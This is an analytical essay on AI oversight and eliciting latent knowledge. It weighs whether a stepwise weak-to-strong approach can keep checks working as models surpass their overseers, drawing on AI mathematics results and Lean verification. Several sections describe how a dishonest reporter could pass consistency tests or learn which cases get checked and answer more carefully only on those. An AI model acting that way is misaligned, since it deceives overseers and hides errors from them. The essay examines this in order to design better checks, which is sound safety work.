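A student that is more accurate than its supervisor is not just simulating that supervisor. But the student had learned from text by people who knew the answers to many of the same questions, so it could have beaten a weak model by predicting what a well-informed person would say. On questions that people can answer, such a student looks the same as a direct translator, so the share of the gap recovered does not show which one the training produced. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* suggests repeating the experiments with third-grade pupils as the supervisors. This would replace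 model errors with human ones, but a student that simulated an educated adult would still outperform the pupils.

The paper warns that its results may be too optimistic, both because future models will be better at imitating people and because superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out than knowledge that appears in human text. The vision experiment partly answers the second concern, since its student saw no image labels during its original training. Many of the experiments were harder in one respect than the stepwise argument requires, because they paired models separated by several orders of magnitude of computation, while the argument needs only modest steps. But the argument needs careful checks after each step, and the chess students had none. The evidence makes it plausible that a reporter can become more accurate than its overseers' labels, but doesn't show whether it would do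 so by reporting what the predictor believes.

### A slightly better model as a source of corrections

The stepwise argument assumes that a model slightly better than its overseers can correct a useful share of their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues considered a similar possibility, but as one a dishonest reporter might exploit.

One proposed way to catch human simulators is to compare a reporter's answers to many related questions. In the earlier vault example with probabilities, a human simulator that is given footage of a safe diamond puts the chance that the diamond is really safe at 50%, and a direct translator puts it at 2%. The predictor estimates that about half of all such plans produce that footage, so the simulator's answers average about 25% over all the plans and the translator's average about 1%. Only the translator's average matches the 1% chance of keeping the diamond safe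 that everyone gave the vault beforehand. Overseers could penalise reporters whose average answers don't match the earlier estimate.

A dishonest reporter could avoid the penalty by finding these inconsistencies itself and adjusting its answers. If it had to run the full predictor many times to do so, translating honestly would probably take less computation. Christiano and colleagues suggested that it could use an intermediate model instead. Suppose the human picture of the world has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N. The intermediate model could find errors in the human picture using an amount of computation that depends on its own size, not the predictor's. The reporter could then pass the consistency test with little computation and without translating what the predictor knows.

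In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a reader objected that the intermediate model would miss most of what the predictor understands. It might recognise the repeated memory reads, but not a more exotic attack. On plans that used such an attack, the dishonest reporter would fail the consistency test and the direct translator would pass, so trainers should be able to set the penalty high enough to favour the direct translator.

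The reply was that the dishonest reporter would do only slightly worse on the test and would make up for it by being faster or simpler. A very high penalty could also backfire, because people are wrong about some of the patterns they expect, and a reporter that matched those expectations would look more consistent than an honest one. The reader asked why the dishonest reporter would do only slightly worse, since a model only twice the size of the human picture should fix only a small fraction of the discrepancies. The answer was that the huge predictor might not forecast much better than the intermediate model, and that a rough guess at where people's probabilities are wrong would remove most of the suspicious patterns, because the largest patterns would come from the largest errors, which the intermediate model is most likely to notice. Both sides relied on intuition rather than calculation.

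If a slightly larger model can correct most of the noticeable errors in human beliefs, overseers would gain a lot from the first step, but a dishonest reporter could use the same corrections to pass their consistency tests. If the model can correct only a few, a dishonest reporter would be easier to detect, but overseers would need many more steps to catch up with the predictor, and any of those steps could fail.

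## Where the argument stops holding

The dispute over intermediate models is about how fast a predictor's knowledge grows beyond what its overseers can check. As that happens, the small-gap argument can fail in at least five ways. Some would undermine the claim that a human simulator does little harm, and others would undermine the claim that the overseers would catch it.

### Five ways it can end

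| What changes | Which claim fails | Earliest sign |
|---|---|---|
| Divergent cases become common | Low harm | Thorough checks of a random sample overturn more of the overseers' first judgments than they used to |
| Checks stop settling them | Detection | Checkers catch fewer planted errors, and reach different verdicts on the same case more often |
| A check costs more than the answer is worth | Detection | Overseers act on a growing share of answers that nobody has examined |
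| The missing knowledge has no counterpart in human concepts | Both | The model's forecasts keep improving, but those of people who study its explanations do not |
| The reporter can tell which cases the overseers will check | Detection | The reporter makes more mistakes on surprise checks than on expected ones |

When divergent cases become common, a human simulator does more harm but is also easier to expose, as long as checks still work.

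Whether a check is worth its cost depends on the stakes. As before, d is the share of divergent questions on which the reporter is wrong, and c the share of those that a check settles. If H is the harm of acting on a wrong answer, a check that costs K pays for itself when

H > K / (d × c)

A 20-minute check at $150 an hour costs $50. If d is 0.002 and c is 0.95, the check is worth making when a wrong answer would do more than about $26,000 of damage. For a check that takes several specialists a week and costs $15,000, with d at 0.02 and c at 0.5, the threshold is $1.5 million. Early checks are worth more than this calculation implies, because the overseers also learn something about the reporter from them.

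A reporter can treat checked cases differently without any plan to deceive. Suppose the overseers always check questions about the camera and rarely check questions about the door. Their labels then record careful verdicts on the camera and first impressions of the door, and a reporter that predicts the labels will learn to answer camera questions more carefully than door questions. If it is wrong on 0.1% of the questions it expects them to check and 2% of the rest, 300 surprise checks on the rest should turn up about six errors, while overseers who had seen only the expected checks would predict none or one. This limits the advice to concentrate checks where the overseers expect to be wrong. Some checks have to be random, because a predictable choice of questions gives the reporter a pattern to learn.

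These changes can come in any order. The argument could stop holding while the model still knows little more than its overseers, if the model can recognise the checks or the budget is overstretched. In mathematics, models have begun to answer questions that no person could, yet some of the checks still work.

### Each domain and each team has its own gap

Friedl and colleagues define a fact as latent only relative to the person who asks about it. Astronomers had inferred the planet Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but none had knowingly observed it until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846, one degree from its calculated position. The telescope made Neptune's existence observable for Galle, while it remained latent for everyone else. Friedl and colleagues also describe a drone that sends camera pictures and laser distance measurements to both an AI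 system and a person. The person receives the same data as the AI but can't interpret the laser measurements, so the AI can still know more than the person does.

Suppose the drone's reporter answers whether the path ahead is clear in 1,000 scenes, and its predictor is right in 980 of them. One team of overseers relies on the camera and is right in 850. Another has software that turns the laser data into a three-dimensional picture, and is right in 970. If neither team is right in any scene where the predictor is wrong, then for the same drone the knowledge gap is 130 scenes for the camera team and 10 for the software team. The software would not help either team judge whether a van in the road was stolen, so a small gap on one kind of question is little evidence of a small gap on another.

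Overseers would therefore have to measure the gap in each domain and measure it again whenever the team or its tools changed. If one specialist left, the argument could stop holding in her field even if the model stayed the same.

### Mathematics after the benchmarks

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics test, has research-level problems that can take experts weeks. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro then reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected problems and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

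OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. That access did not obviously help GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the ones Epoch AI held back, though the difference could be chance.

Saturating a benchmark does not by itself show that a model knows more than its overseers, because mathematicians wrote the problems and already had the answers. Open problems are a better test. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation each.

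OpenAI then announced on 26 October that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* notes that researchers had long assumed the hypothesis was true. If the disproof holds up, this is a clear divergent case. In September, a human simulator would have said the hypothesis was "probably" true, while a direct translator attached to a predictor that had found the disproof would have said it was false.

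### What a formal proof settles

Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. To pass, a proof must compile without extra axioms or the keyword "sorry", which marks a missing step. The check works the same way whether the author is a student or a system far more capable than any mathematician, so for such claims c stays close to 1 however large the gap becomes.

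Formal proof also reduces the work of checking. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade. They run to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), but someone who trusts Lean can read just the formal statements and the definitions they use, and leave the rest to the computer. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* gives OpenAI's figures for its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 hours, about a fifth as long, to formalise and verify it.

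*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 open mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős, each of which a model has to prove or disprove in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. An accepted proof shows that the model has gone beyond what mathematicians knew in August 2026. A failure shows little, because the model may have found an argument and been unable to formalise it, so the score is a lower bound on the gap between what the model knows and what mathematicians know. The low score also suggests that this gap is very uneven, since the same model had solved nearly all of Tier 4.

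Some of the manuscripts without Lean proofs, which lacked this check, contained errors. One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised fourteen others, as reported in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The total of 17 out of 722, or 2.4%, is a minimum, since people had hardly begun to read the manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit had found the problems.

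By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. The share of results with formal proofs may vary by field. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts close to his speciality and told New Scientist that only one had a formal proof.

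### What a formal proof leaves out

Lean checks that a formal statement follows from its axioms and definitions. It does not check that the statement means what people think it means, or that an accompanying paper gives the same argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how far the two can differ with a simple example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that the polynomial

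p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative for x ≥ −1. The bad proof factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where p is actually 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for this argument as a Lean proof, the model returned a valid one with the correct factors. Anyone who treated the compiled code as a check on the original argument would have accepted a false one.

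Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order m using derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs derivatives up to order m + 5. For another estimate, the code contains a different bound with a different proof. They claim only that the code is no evidence that the paper is right, not that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI has said that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

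Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose into formal language is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. No automatic translator can therefore always be right, but a person can still compare one short statement with its translation, and for a famous problem many people can make that comparison. Checking the translation is harder when a result depends on hundreds of new definitions, all written by the model.

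For a reporter, this means a formal proof can settle "Is this theorem true?" but not "Is this the reason?" or "Does this matter?". A proof also doesn't show that anyone has understood the result. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. This could be an early sign of knowledge that doesn't correspond to any human concepts, but bad writing is a simpler explanation because he knew the problem well.

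The volume of work also strains the people who would have to check it. In *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs*, Alexander Gerko points out that there are already too few mathematicians to process the results people produce with AI. Even OpenAI's guide to its October release, which is a list of abstracts, is about 40 pages long.

### Work without a proof checker

Research proofs written in ordinary language already lack this kind of check. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the correctness of such proofs as "hard to establish without expert review". After experts commented, OpenAI thought at least five of its attempts were probably right. By then, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts had rejected one the company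 had been confident about, and several others were still under review.

Longer arguments take longer to settle. OpenAI also said in October that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, is mathematically sound. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it.

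Weaker AI systems cannot reliably replace those experts. When Information Age's contributor asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results from the October release, it called the result "a serious hallucination" and advised a full expert audit. Without that audit, we can't tell whether the verdict reflects an error in the manuscript or the limits of the weaker model.

Most questions outside mathematics have no formal statement to check. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' debates did only a little better than chance, and they could not have used a proof assistant to find out whether a new kind of organism is dangerous. Alignment research is probably more like those debates than like proving theorems in Lean. Researchers can prove theorems about idealised agents, as Friedl and colleagues did, but nobody has written a formal statement that a particular network reports what it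 believes.

So the argument may already fail for some teams and subjects while it still holds for others where the model is further ahead. Number theorists with Lean can check a result that none of them could have found, but a team that uses the same model to propose alignment methods might be unable to check a proposal only slightly better than the team's own. This is a problem for the small-gap argument because its last premise depends on checking alignment research.

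### How long a small gap lasts

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year, using data up to December 2025. A later update for September 2026 put the rate at 14 points a year.

If a team's checks worked until a model was 5 points ahead of the team, leading models that started level with the team would reach that limit in about four months. A margin of 15 points would last about a year. If a developer spent three months training a reporter, checking it and learning from its answers, leading models would gain 3.5 to 4 points in that time. Nobody knows the true margin for any team, so the calculation only shows that the margin would need to be fairly large for the stepwise argument to hold for long.

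The margin also disappears at different times in different fields. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index, 170 on the mathematics version and 164 on the software engineering version. If points on these scales are comparable, the six-point difference between mathematics and software engineering equals about five months of progress. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower than GPT-6 Astra overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167.

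Even a domain version of the index does not measure the knowledge gap, for several reasons.

- It ranks models against one another, and no team of overseers has a place on the scale.
- Most benchmarks need an answer key, so they mainly test questions that people have already answered. A model can gain points by learning what its overseers know, which leaves the knowledge gap as it was.
- The overseers can change too. A team that adopts Lean may narrow its gap in mathematics while the index rises.
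- A point has no fixed meaning in terms of questions. A model with a score of 166 solved nearly all of Tier 4 and 3% of the open Erdős problems.

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at the Collège de France and Cambridge, compared AI systems directly with people. He told Sky News that during 2026 the systems had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to near that of a top researcher, as reported in Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. If he is right, a team of good doctoral students could have been ahead of the best models in January and well behind them by October. His impression is not a measurement, but it describes the quantity that matters better than the index does.

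Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Together with the model's successes, these failures would show where its knowledge runs out, at least on the problems OpenAI chose.

### An abrupt end or a gradual one

ARC's researchers fear that the checks will stop working suddenly and without warning. They favour using multiple cameras and attentive evaluators, but say that whether such measures succeed is "at best an empirical contingency". They also say that people who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI are in an "unnecessarily dangerous and unstable situation". Overseers who devise a new check each time an old one fails would be in much the same position. The more hopeful view is that checks will fail gradually, starting with the hardest questions, and that overseers will notice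 in time to stop.

Both could be true of the same process, depending on how often overseers measure it. Suppose the share of errors that a check catches falls from 95% to 5% as models gain W points on the index, and that models gain 15 points a year. If W is 30, the decline takes two years, and overseers who test a new model every three months will have about eight readings during it. If W is 3, the decline takes about ten weeks and could fall entirely between two tests.

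Tier 4 offers some support for the hopeful view. Scores rose quickly, from about 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months, but intermediate scores of 13% and 38% gave some warning to anyone following them. Epoch AI could measure this progress because it had an answer key. On questions without one, a model could have improved just as much without any score revealing it, which is closer to what ARC fears.

To tell the two apart, overseers would need to repeat the same measurements on each new model, at a fixed cost per check.

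- They could plant errors of graded difficulty and record what share checkers catch at each grade. Some should come from the new model itself, instructed to write convincing wrong answers, since errors that people invent test only for tricks that people can think of. A gradual end would show up first in the hardest grade.
- They could use Lean as a hidden answer key. Mathematicians would judge claims from ordinary written arguments, some for true statements and some for statements that Lean has disproved, and learn the formal verdict only afterwards. This would show how well ordinary checks work across a known and possibly large gap.
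- They could record how often later events overturn answers that had passed a check. If this share rises while the checkers remain equally confident, the checks are failing unnoticed.
- They could compare surprise checks with expected ones. A model that learned to recognise checks might do so between one version and the next, and its record on expected checks would improve.

A slow decline in the easier grades over several models would support the hopeful view, but only for the domain where the overseers measured it. A steady record followed by a collapse in one generation would support ARC's view. However, overseers would also see a steady record until the collapse if their planted errors were too easy to reveal a decline.
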